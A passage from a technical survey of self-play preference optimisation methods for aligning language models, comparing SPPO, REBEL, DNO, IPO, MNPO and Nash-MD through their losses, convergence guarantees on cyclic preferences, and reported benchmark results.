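The constant makes more sense as a baseline, a number that reinforcement learning algorithms subtract from the reward to reduce noise. All log-ratios are zero at the start of a round, so the first gradient step on SPPO's loss weights the gradient of each response's log-probability in proportion to P̂(y) − ½. If the data were unselected samples from π_t, subtracting a different constant would not change the average direction of this step. But training keeps only the best and worst of five responses, so in practice the constant also affects the direction.

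*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of SPPO, notes that the average win rate would be the ideal baseline but that small batches give poor estimates of it. The paper uses one half instead because that is the average once training has converged, although by symmetry one half is the average in every round.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same target without a normaliser. In its derivation, the reward that best separates winning from losing responses, with a penalty on the reward's square, is proportional to the win rate minus one half.

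The baseline of one half and the convergence proof both require the two win probabilities for each pair of responses to add up to one. If a judge's position bias let the policy beat its own copy 60% of the time, subtracting one half would give an average response a target of 0.1η instead of zero. *S-SPPO* (2026), another variant, is designed to keep the sum at one.

### Losses that cancel the normaliser

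Z_t cancels in the difference between two responses' log-ratios, as the constant did in DPO. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to fit that difference to the difference between the responses' rewards. For general preferences, the win rate against π_t replaces the reward. *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also fits differences in win rates, but uses cross-entropy, the loss for predicting probabilities. IPO is also a method of this kind if the developer resets its reference policy to π_t in every round and sets τ = 1/η.

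| Method | Loss for two responses y and y' |
|---|---|
| SPPO | [ℓ(y) − η(P̂(y) − ½)]² + [ℓ(y') − η(P̂(y') − ½)]² |
| REBEL | [ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') − η(P̂(y) − P̂(y'))]² |
| DNO | cross-entropy between σ(P̂(y) − P̂(y')) and σ((ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))/η) |
| Iterated IPO | [ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻) − η/2]², where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser |

The IPO loss, in the form given by *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), uses individual preference labels, which average out to a win rate over many comparisons. If y beats y' with probability P(y≻y'), the target for ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') is η/2 with that probability and −η/2 otherwise, so its mean is η(P(y≻y') − ½). Each response is compared with many opponents drawn from π_t, and the log-ratios that best fit all these targets are ℓ(y) = ηP(y≻π_t) plus a constant. Given unlimited data, all four losses therefore rank responses by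 the same win rates, and the three difference losses lead to the exact update.

Gao and colleagues show that if the squared error of the regression is at most ε in every round, at least one of the T policies comes within a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε) of the reward of any comparison policy. C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the comparison policy and its probability under the distribution that supplies the second response. If a good response almost never appears in the data, C is very large and the guarantee is weak.

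The REBEL experiments used reward models that score one response at a time, so they do not test the method on cyclic preferences. They do show that its regression is a workable replacement for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a more complex reinforcement learning algorithm. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for DPO. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL reached 78.1% and PPO 77.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between REBEL's runs.

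DNO's practical version departs further from its theory. According to Wu and colleagues, it trains with the ordinary DPO loss on selected pairs.

### Whether the winner becomes more likely

Wu and colleagues argue that difference losses have a weakness when each prompt has only a few responses. Such a loss constrains the gap between two log-ratios but not their individual values, so both responses can become less likely without any penalty.

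Suppose that, in the first round of the running example, the data contain A and C but not B. With η = 1, the difference loss is zero whenever A's log-ratio exceeds C's by 0.133. Log-ratios of −0.4 for A and −0.533 for C meet this condition, but they reduce A to 22% and C to 20%, leaving 58% for B, the worst response against the current policy. SPPO's loss has a separate target for each log-ratio, 0.1 for A and −0.033 for C, and meeting both puts A at 37%, C at 32% and B at 31%.

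Something similar happens with DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in a test set fell after training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability has to go to responses outside the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response, but also of responses with similar meaning. The paper suggests that these side effects can lower a preferred response's probability when a model trains on many pairs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that the effect comes from similarity between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses.

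This evidence supports the concern, but it is not always a mistake for the winner's probability to fall. The exact update raises a response's probability only if its win rate exceeds (log Z_t)/η, which is at least one half and can be much higher. The best of five samples may not reach that threshold, in which case it should become less likely. SPPO's loss prevents the drift in the A and C example by fixing the level of the log-ratios, but that level is wrong when η is large.

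### The theorem and the experiments

Wu and colleagues prove that, if η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof relies on a 1999 theorem by Freund and Schapire and assumes that each round carries out the multiplicative-weights update exactly. The experiments differed from these conditions in almost every respect:

| | Theorem | Experiments |
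|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | As many as the desired accuracy requires | 3 |
| Step size η | Proportional to 1/√T | 1000 |
| Normaliser | Exact | η/2 |
| Training in each round | Exact solution | One pass over about 20,000 prompts |
| Responses | The full distribution π_t | Best and worst of five |
| Final model | Average policy | Latest iterate |

Even with a suitable η, the guarantee requires too many rounds to be practical for a language model. Suppose an opponent always gives the same 300-token response, to which the starting model assigns a log-probability of −300, or about 37% per token. The three-step proof then has L = 300, and limiting that opponent's advantage to the level of a 0.1 duality gap takes 60,000 rounds. Fewer rounds may be enough because this is a worst-case guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect an equilibrium after three rounds. With η = 1000, the same formula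 gives an upper bound of about 250 on the duality gap, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1.

Such a large η also makes the targets extreme. A win rate of 0.6 gives a target log-ratio of 1000 × 0.1 = 100, which would make the response about 10⁴³ times as likely. With five samples, targets range from −400 to 400. In the running example, A starts with a probability of one third and can become at most three times as likely, so its log-ratio cannot exceed 1.10. With η = 1000, the exact update would make the policy give A almost every time after one round and C almost every time after three.

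A long response can reach a large log-ratio through small increases in the probability of each token. A 500-token response reaches 100 if each token becomes about 22% more likely. But typical responses cannot gain this much. The new probabilities must add up to one, so the responses that become at least e¹⁰⁰ times as likely can have had a combined probability of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the old policy. A model could approach such targets only by memorising the particular responses in its training data.

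Training almost certainly stopped long before that. With 64 prompts per batch, one pass is only a little over 300 parameter updates, and the peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is small. The schedule covered 18 passes, with the first tenth used to raise the learning rate gradually. If that tenth was calculated from all 18 passes, the single pass that Wu and colleagues used ended before the learning rate reached its peak.

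While the log-ratios are small compared with their targets, SPPO's loss behaves much like the policy-gradient step described above. It pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to P̂(y) − ½, and η mainly sets the scale of the gradient. Common optimisers for language models largely remove that scale, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far the policy moves in a round. The value η = 1000 is therefore not a step size in the theorem's sense.

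### What three rounds achieved

Wu and colleagues started from two small models that had already learned to follow instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They split about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset into three parts and used one part per round. For comparison, they trained Mistral with iterated DPO and IPO under the same scheme, and chose the settings for each method by its win rate under PairRM. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0:

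| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters per response, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B, iterated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, iterated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 2,066 |

After one round, the three methods are within about a point of each other on Mistral. SPPO then pulls ahead because it keeps improving while the other two decline. The paper's text gives IPO's win rate as 25.45%, but the highest IPO value in its results table is 23.78%. When PairRM is the judge, IPO ranks above SPPO in the last round, which the section on checking trained models discusses.

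The size of SPPO's lead is less certain. The company Snorkel had published a Mistral model trained with three rounds of iterated DPO, using the same prompts and preference model, and it scored 26.4%. That is 4.1 points above Wu and colleagues' own third-round DPO model and only 2.1 points below SPPO, so differences in implementation can matter more than the choice between the SPPO and DPO losses.

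SPPO also raised Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's model. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round and recovered to 7.59 by the third. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop.

"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" repeats its Mistral experiment with K = 2, estimating win rates from the selected winner and loser alone, to check how much the estimate matters. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 28.3% instead of 28.5%, the raw win rate was 28.2% instead of 31.0%, and responses were about 200 characters shorter. Training therefore works with a rough estimate of the win rate. The experiment does not show that two samples per prompt are enough, because PairRM still chose the winner and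 loser from five.

The results on academic benchmarks were mixed. The table shows average scores over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-7B, iterated DPO | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| Mistral-7B, iterated IPO | 65.7 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

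With SPPO, Mistral's average peaked in the second round, then declined slightly but stayed above the starting score. With DPO and IPO, it ended below the starting score. DPO's largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Mistral's score fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Llama's average rose in every SPPO round, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.9% to 74.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the declines to an "alignment tax", meaning training a model to give preferred answers can reduce its other abilities.

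They also argue that SPPO did not over-optimise, that is, exploit PairRM's errors at the expense of real quality. As evidence, they report that sampling 16 responses and letting PairRM pick the best still raised the third-round Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. Tang and colleagues disagree. They note that nothing in SPPO keeps the policy near its starting point over several rounds, and that a preference model of PairRM's size may be unreliable once the policy has moved away. By adding penalties for moving away from the reference policy, they raised the win rate to 35.4% for Mistral and 43.7% for Llama. The gain from PairRM's choices shows that its judgements were still useful, but does not rule out that training had already exploited some of its errors.

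The feedback model may matter as much as the loss. Gao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with REBEL on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, about 20 times the size of PairRM. The length-controlled win rate was 48.3% after one round, 50.0% after two and 49.7% after three. DPO reached 44.9% on the first round's data. REBEL's Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 in the first round to 30.0 in the third, and Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting. One round of REBEL with this larger reward model scored higher than three rounds of SPPO with PairRM. REBEL's loss cancels the normaliser, and its reward cannot represent cyclic preferences.

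## Why beating the previous version is not enough

In each exact round of self-play, the new policy beats the old one. But when preferences are cyclic, a long run of such wins can move the policy further from equilibrium.

### The guarantee for one round

Rosset and colleagues derive the guarantee from the objective behind the multiplicative-weights update. The new policy π_{t+1} maximises P(π≻π_t) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t). The old policy π_t scores exactly one half on this objective, because it ties with itself and has no divergence from itself. The maximiser cannot score less, so

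P(π_{t+1}≻π_t) ≥ ½ + (1/η) KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

The new policy therefore wins more than half the time unless the update changed nothing. In the first round of the running example, with η = 1, the KL term is 0.0027, which guarantees a win rate of 50.27%. The actual win rate is 50.53%. The margin is about twice the guaranteed one because it equals exactly

(1/η) [KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_{t+1})],

and the two divergences are almost equal when the step is small.

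Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. They offer it as a practical answer to a weakness in their theory, where they prove convergence only for the average policy. The improvement depends on each round's regression fitting its target accurately. They suggest using validation data to choose which iterate to deploy. But the inequality compares each policy only with the one immediately before it.

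### Sixty wins in a row

Policies can beat one another in a cycle, just as responses can. In the running example, we can move from "always A" to "always C", then to "always B" and back to "always A", and each step produces a policy that clearly beats the previous one.

Small steps produce the same behaviour, only more slowly. The table shows the exact update in the running example, with η = 1 and equal starting probabilities. The fifth column gives KL(π⋆‖π_t), the divergence of the equilibrium policy π⋆ from the current policy. The last two columns give the best opponent's win rate, first against the current policy and then against an equal mixture of all earlier policies.

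| Policy | A | B | C | Divergence | Best opponent against this policy | Best opponent against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.143 | 60.0% | – |
| 11 | 57.1% | 9.4% | 33.6% | 0.167 | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| 21 | 46.2% | 2.4% | 51.4% | 0.177 | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| 31 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 71.2% | 0.186 | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| 41 | 13.6% | 3.7% | 82.6% | 0.192 | 61.1% | 52.4% |
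| 51 | 7.8% | 12.8% | 79.4% | 0.200 | 62.8% | 51.9% |
| 61 | 9.4% | 37.1% | 53.4% | 0.219 | 59.5% | 50.9% |
| 71 | 34.8% | 39.2% | 26.0% | 0.250 | 63.1% | 50.4% |

Every policy in this sequence beats the one before it, with a win rate between 50.1% and 50.9%, yet policy 61 loses to policy 1 in 53% of comparisons. By round 71, the policy has circled the equilibrium once and lies in the same direction from it as policy 1 did, but about 30% further away.

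The divergence rises in every round, and in the first round it goes from 0.143 to 0.146. The best opponent's win rate falls at first and then rises, so how hard the final policy is to beat depends on when training stops. Policy 31 is harder to beat than the starting policy, but policy 71 is easier.

The average policy does much better than any of the policies in the table. An equal mixture of the first 70 policies gives A 27.7% of the time, B 14.9% and C 57.4%, close to the equilibrium's 28.6%, 14.3% and 57.1%.

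### Why the divergence keeps growing

The spiral does not depend on these particular numbers. It occurs whenever the equilibrium policy gives every response positive probability, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update and average it over responses drawn from π⋆. This gives KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π⋆‖π_t) = log Z_t − ηP(π⋆≻π_t).
2. Every response that an equilibrium policy uses wins exactly half the time against it. Here π⋆ uses all of them, so P(π⋆≻π_t) = ½ whatever π_t is.
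3. Z_t is the average of exp(ηP(y≻π_t)) over responses from π_t, and the exponents average η/2. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z_t ≥ η/2.

Each exact update therefore increases the divergence, unless all responses have the same win rate against π_t. If π_t gives every response some probability, the win rates are equal only at equilibrium. The increase is exactly KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}), which follows from the formula for log Z_t in the previous section.

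Reducing the step size slows the spiral but does not reverse it. The increase per round is roughly proportional to η², and the number of rounds in a loop is roughly proportional to 1/η. The drift per loop therefore shrinks only in proportion to η.

If the steps are small enough, the average policy still approaches equilibrium, because the regret bound from the previous section holds wherever the latest policy ends up.

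If the equilibrium policy π⋆ leaves out some responses that π_t still gives, π⋆ can win more than half the time against π_t in step 2, and the divergence can fall. Once π_t stops giving those responses, this ends, and if the equilibrium is a mixture, π_t starts to spiral among the remaining responses.

### Why a Condorcet winner prevents the spiral

When one response y⋆ beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives y⋆ and wins more than half the time against every other policy. Because of this advantage, the updates pull the current policy towards equilibrium, and with small steps this pull is stronger than the outward drift.

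Suppose y⋆ beats every other response with probability at least ½ + δ, and the current policy gives a response other than y⋆ with probability p. The equilibrium policy then beats the current policy with probability at least ½ + δp, which reduces the divergence by at least ηδp. The outward drift, log Z_t − η/2, is at most (5/16)η²p when η ≤ 2, so the divergence falls in every round if η < 3.2δ.

For example, if P(C≻A) were 0.4 instead of 0.6, A would be the Condorcet winner with δ = 0.1, and any η below 0.32 would make A more likely in every round. In the original example, π⋆ has no such advantage, so even the smallest step moves the policy away from π⋆.

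### Earlier methods on a small cyclic game

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) compared several training methods on a game with three responses. The second response beats the first 90% of the time, the third beats the second 90% of the time, and the first beats the third 80% of the time. At equilibrium, the three responses have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. All the methods started from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

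| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Moves away from the equilibrium in widening loops |
| Iterative DPO | Jumps between policies that almost always give one response |
| Iterative IPO | Matches multiplicative weights, apart from sampling error |
| SPPO | Cycles much as multiplicative weights does |
| INPO | Converges, but to a different policy |
| COMAL | Converges to the equilibrium |

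Iterative DPO cycles most abruptly. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues suggest that the policy settles on one response in each round, then switches when the next round's comparisons favour a response that beats it. SPPO's constant normaliser made little difference here.

INPO avoids the spiral by penalising distance from a fixed reference policy, but the penalty also moves the policy it converges to away from the original game's Nash equilibrium. COMAL removes this error by repeatedly updating the reference policy.

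The experiment isolates the update rule well, because each method had as many samples as it needed and the policy had only three probabilities to learn. The same researchers' language model experiments give much weaker evidence of spiralling. The 2026 version of *COMAL* reports training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for up to 18 rounds with iterative IPO and INPO. With η = 500, both methods deteriorated rapidly in the seventh round. Cycling is an unlikely explanation, because INPO should not spiral and it deteriorated at the same time as iterative IPO. Reducing η to about 10 stabilised both methods. Qwen2.5-7B remained stable even at η = 500, and the researchers suspect that Llama's extensive earlier training made it harder to update safely.

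These runs could not have contained a preference cycle. The preference function was an equal average of two Bradley–Terry models with scores r₁ and r₂, so it favours y over y' exactly when r₁(y) + r₂(y) > r₁(y') + r₂(y'). This sum ranks all the responses, so every prompt without ties has a Condorcet winner.

### Deploying the average policy

Since the average policy converges, a developer could deploy it. To do so exactly, the developer keeps every checkpoint and draws one at random for each response. Switching checkpoints between tokens would produce a different distribution.

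Storage grows with the number of rounds. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 70 checkpoints take more than a terabyte. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that all the models must be available at the same time. In 2024 they knew of nobody who had deployed a language model this way. Rosset and colleagues also consider this kind of deployment unrealistic.

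Each response need not take more computation, since only the chosen checkpoint generates it. The difficulty is keeping many models in memory, or loading them on demand, and splitting incoming requests among them. Three checkpoints would be manageable, but the theoretical guarantee for an average of three is weak.

The average is easier to use as the opponent during training, because the developer can sample past checkpoints to generate the opposing responses without serving those checkpoints to users. In the extreme version, known as fictitious play, each new policy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. The latest policy does not, because a best reply normally gives one response every time, so a developer who wants the equilibrium policy still has to deploy the average.

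### Averaging weights instead of policies

Munos and colleagues proposed a cheaper opponent, Nash-EMA, which replaces the collection of checkpoints with one network. Its weights w̄ are an exponential moving average of the weights w_t of past iterates:

w̄_t = γw̄_{t−1} + (1 − γ)w_t,

where γ is slightly below one. Recent iterates count most, and the developer stores only one extra copy of the model.

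Averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies. Even in a very simple model whose weights are the log-probabilities of the three responses, before rescaling, it gives a geometric mean of probabilities instead of an ordinary mean:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 90.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Second policy | 0.1% | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| Equal mixture of the policies | 45.05% | 45.05% | 9.9% |
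| Policy with averaged weights | 18.9% | 18.9% | 62.3% |

Neither policy gives C even 10% of the time, but the averaged model gives it most of the time. In a real network, weights and probabilities are related in a more complicated way, so the result is harder to predict. The two kinds of average are close when the iterates are similar and differ most when the policy has moved a long way around a cycle, which is when the average matters most.

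The convergence proof for the average policy therefore does not apply to averaged weights. A moving average of the weights may still be a useful opponent, since it changes more slowly than the latest iterate.

### Training against several past policies

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to n players. They argue that training against one opponent at a time makes the policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. Each player i in their method, MNPO, maximises

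P(π_i ≻ the other n − 1 policies) − τ KL(π_i‖π_ref).

The first term is the probability that the judge prefers player i's response to the other players' responses as a group. A policy is an equilibrium if no player can gain by switching away from it while the others keep using it. This version of the duality gap is the most that one player could gain by switching.

The update multiplies two quantities:

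new π_i(y) ∝ [geometric mean of π_j(y)] × exp(η × average of P(y≻π_j)),

where both averages cover the players j other than i. It replaces the group comparison in the objective with an average of pairwise win rates, and leaves out the KL penalty.

If all the players start from the same policy, this update is equivalent to the two-player version. They follow the same rule and remain identical, so the geometric mean is π_t and the average win rate is P(y≻π_t). For any number of players, the result is the multiplicative-weights update, whose policies spiral outward, so the convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, at the usual rate of 1/√T.

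The practical algorithm uses past checkpoints as the other players. With a squared loss, it trains on

[log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − Σ_j λ_j log(π_{t−j}(y⁺)/π_{t−j}(y⁻)) − target]²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and λ_j is the weight of the policy from j rounds before the current one. The target can be a constant or come from a reward model.

Both responses come from the current policy, so the judge never compares responses from older policies, which act instead as a blended reference for the update. This is consistent with Wu, Huang and colleagues' own classification, which lists INPO as a three-player method because its loss refers to two policies, the current one and the fixed reference.

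A blended reference could still reduce the spiral on cyclic preferences, depending on how far back its weights extend. Suppose the weights λ_j, where j counts steps back from the latest policy, add up to one, the target is the exact difference in win rates, and the policy is near an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. In a linear approximation, small steps then spiral outwards if Σ_j j²λ_j is below 1 and inwards if it is above 1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the latest two policies give 0.3, which only slows the outward movement. Equal weights on the latest three give 5/3, which reverses it.

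Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. GPT-5-mini judged the results, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are length-controlled:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

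MNPO leads INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone could produce a difference about as large as the second lead. The starting model already scored above GPT-5's 41.42% on Arena-Hard, so MNPO's win over GPT-5 there, which the paper highlights, is better evidence of how this judge scores GPT-5 than of how good MNPO is.

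On four mathematics and coding tests, MNPO has the highest average, 48.10 against 47.33 for SPPO. Its lead comes from solving one of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, a score of 3.33%, while the other trained versions solve none. Without that test, SPPO is slightly ahead, 63.10 to 63.03.

The feedback in these experiments came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response separately. Preferences based on a single score cannot form a cycle, so MNPO's gains must have another cause, such as a smoother update or better-tuned settings. The conference version of the paper (2026) presents the method as a way to handle non-transitive preferences, but testing that claim would require a preference model that can represent cycles and enough rounds for the policy to move around one.

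## Keeping the policy near a reference so that the final model converges

When preferences are cyclic, exact self-play updates can push the latest policy away from equilibrium while only the average policy converges. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy π_ref can reverse this drift. The latest policy then converges without averaging, but to the equilibrium of the regularised game rather than the original one.

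### Why the regularised game has only one equilibrium

In the regularised game, each player's payoff is its win rate, minus τ times its own KL divergence from π_ref and plus τ times the opponent's. A player has no control over the opponent's divergence. Finding the best reply to π' is therefore the RLHF problem with the win rate P(y≻π') as the reward, and the solution is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π')/τ). At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

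π⋆_τ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π⋆_τ)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Responses with higher win rates gain probability, but every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some.

Munos and colleagues prove that there is only one such policy. Their argument rests on a cancellation, which is easiest to see by supposing that π and π' both satisfy the condition above:

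1. Take logarithms of the two conditions and subtract. This gives log(π(y)/π'(y)) = [P(y≻π) − P(y≻π')]/τ plus a constant.
2. Average both sides over responses from π, then over responses from π', and subtract the second average from the first. The left-hand side becomes KL(π‖π') + KL(π'‖π).
3. The right-hand side becomes [P(π≻π) − P(π≻π') − P(π'≻π) + P(π'≻π')]/τ. The first and last terms are each one half and the middle two add up to one, so the total is zero.

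Both divergences are therefore zero, and π and π' are the same policy.

In the running example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium condition reduces to log(a/c) = 7b − 1 and log(a/b) = 4 − 7c. The solution is a = 43.4%, b = 14.8% and c = 41.8%.

### How the penalty damps the spiral

Adding the penalty to the multiplicative-weights update gives

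π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y≻π_t)).

Each round now moves the policy part of the way back towards the reference before rewarding the responses that win. This is online mirror descent on the regularised game, called regularised mirror descent below. The table applies it to the running example with η = 1 and τ = 0.1. The last two columns show the best opponent's win rate in the original game, with the penalty and without it:

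| Policy | A | B | C | Best opponent, with penalty | Best opponent, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 11 | 49.9% | 15.9% | 34.3% | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| 21 | 45.7% | 13.1% | 41.2% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| 31 | 43.0% | 14.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| 71 | 43.4% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 51.7% | 63.1% |

The policy still circles, but each loop is much smaller than the last. Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the divergence KL(π⋆_τ‖π_t) by about

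(1 − ητ)² + η²ω²,

where ω measures how quickly the cycle turns the policy and is about 0.115 here. The first term is the penalty's inward pull and the second is the outward drift. With η = 1 they add up to 0.82, so the divergence falls by 18% per round. Without the penalty, the first term is 1 and the divergence grows by about 1% per round.

The penalty's pull is proportional to the step size η and the outward drift is proportional to η², so reducing η weakens the drift more than the pull. In this example, the policy converges if η is below 8.6 and spirals outwards if η is larger.

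### The price of the penalty

The policy in the last row is not the equilibrium of the original game. "Always A" beats it 51.7% of the time and "always C" beats it 51.4%, so its duality gap is 0.035. This is much smaller than the gap of 0.2 for "always A" or the reference policy.

How often another policy can beat the regularised equilibrium depends heavily on the reference. If the reference gives A and B 49.5% of the time each and C only 1%, the regularised equilibrium at the same τ gives A 93.3% of the time, B 2.3% and C 4.4%. A policy that always gives C beats this equilibrium 58.9% of the time. The penalty keeps the probability of a response low if the reference rarely produces it, even when it is the best reply to everything else the policy produces.

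In general, the equilibrium condition guarantees

P(π≻π⋆_τ) ≤ ½ + τ [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π⋆_τ‖π_ref)].

An opponent can beat π⋆_τ more than half the time only if it is further from the reference. With τ = 0.008, an opponent whose divergence from the reference is 10 units larger can win at most 58% of the time. For very distant opponents, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

A penalty can also make the game's solution differ from that of reward maximisation, even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with scores 0, log 9 and log 2. To imitate a strong penalty, they require the policy to give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Reward maximisation mixes the first two responses, because the second's high score outweighs the first's low one. Always giving the third response has a lower average score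 but beats that mixture 50.5% of the time.

### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent) to converge to the regularised equilibrium without storing old policies. One round has three steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture, P(y≻π̃_t).
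3. Set π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π̃_t)).

The only difference from regularised mirror descent is the opponent, which is now the mixture instead of π_t. The convergence theorem states that in every round

KL(π⋆_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π⋆_τ‖π_t) + 2η².

In the proof, moving to the mixture brings the policy closer to π⋆_τ, apart from a term for the two policies' penalties. The update against the mixture then adds at most η[½ − P(π⋆_τ≻π̃_t)] + 2η² to the distance. The penalty term and the win rate together make up π⋆_τ's payoff in the regularised game, which is at least one half, so these terms add at most 2η² in total.

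If the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)), however rare a response is under the reference policy. A comparable bound for regularised mirror descent depends on that rarity, because the update contains log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), which can be very large. Nash-MD handles this term exactly, in the step that forms the mixture, and the remaining payoffs all lie between 0 and 1.

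The bound is loose on easy problems. For τ = 0.1, it guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds, while regularised mirror descent with η = 1 reaches it in 12 rounds of the running example. The shrinking step size also matters. With η fixed at 1, Nash-MD settles at 44.8% A, 14.1% B and 41.1% C, slightly away from the regularised equilibrium, because its opponent always stays a little closer to the reference than the policy does.

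### Nash-MD on text summarisation

A language model can't sample directly from a geometric mixture of whole responses, because normalising the mixture would require a sum over every possible text. The practical version, Nash-MD-PG, mixes one token at a time. It adds the two models' log-probabilities for the next token with weights 1 − β and β, normalises the result and samples from it. Munos and colleagues note that the resulting distribution differs from the mixture in the theorem, but they don't establish by how much. Nash-MD-PG also requires running both models to generate each opposing response.

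The algorithm then takes a policy-gradient step. It changes the log-probability of the current policy's response y in proportion to

P(y≻y') − ½ − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where y' is the mixture's response. The mixing weight β is a separate setting, no longer tied to ητ. At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, which is ordinary self-play. At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy.

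They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Every policy started from the same supervised model, which also served as the reference, and trained for 10,000 steps. The penalty strength τ was 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game-based methods. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison:

| Mixing weight β | Against the supervised model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
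|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy trained only to beat the supervised model, at the bottom of the table, gives the clearest result. It beats that model less often than any other policy does, and loses badly to the other policies. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors on the supervised model's summaries.

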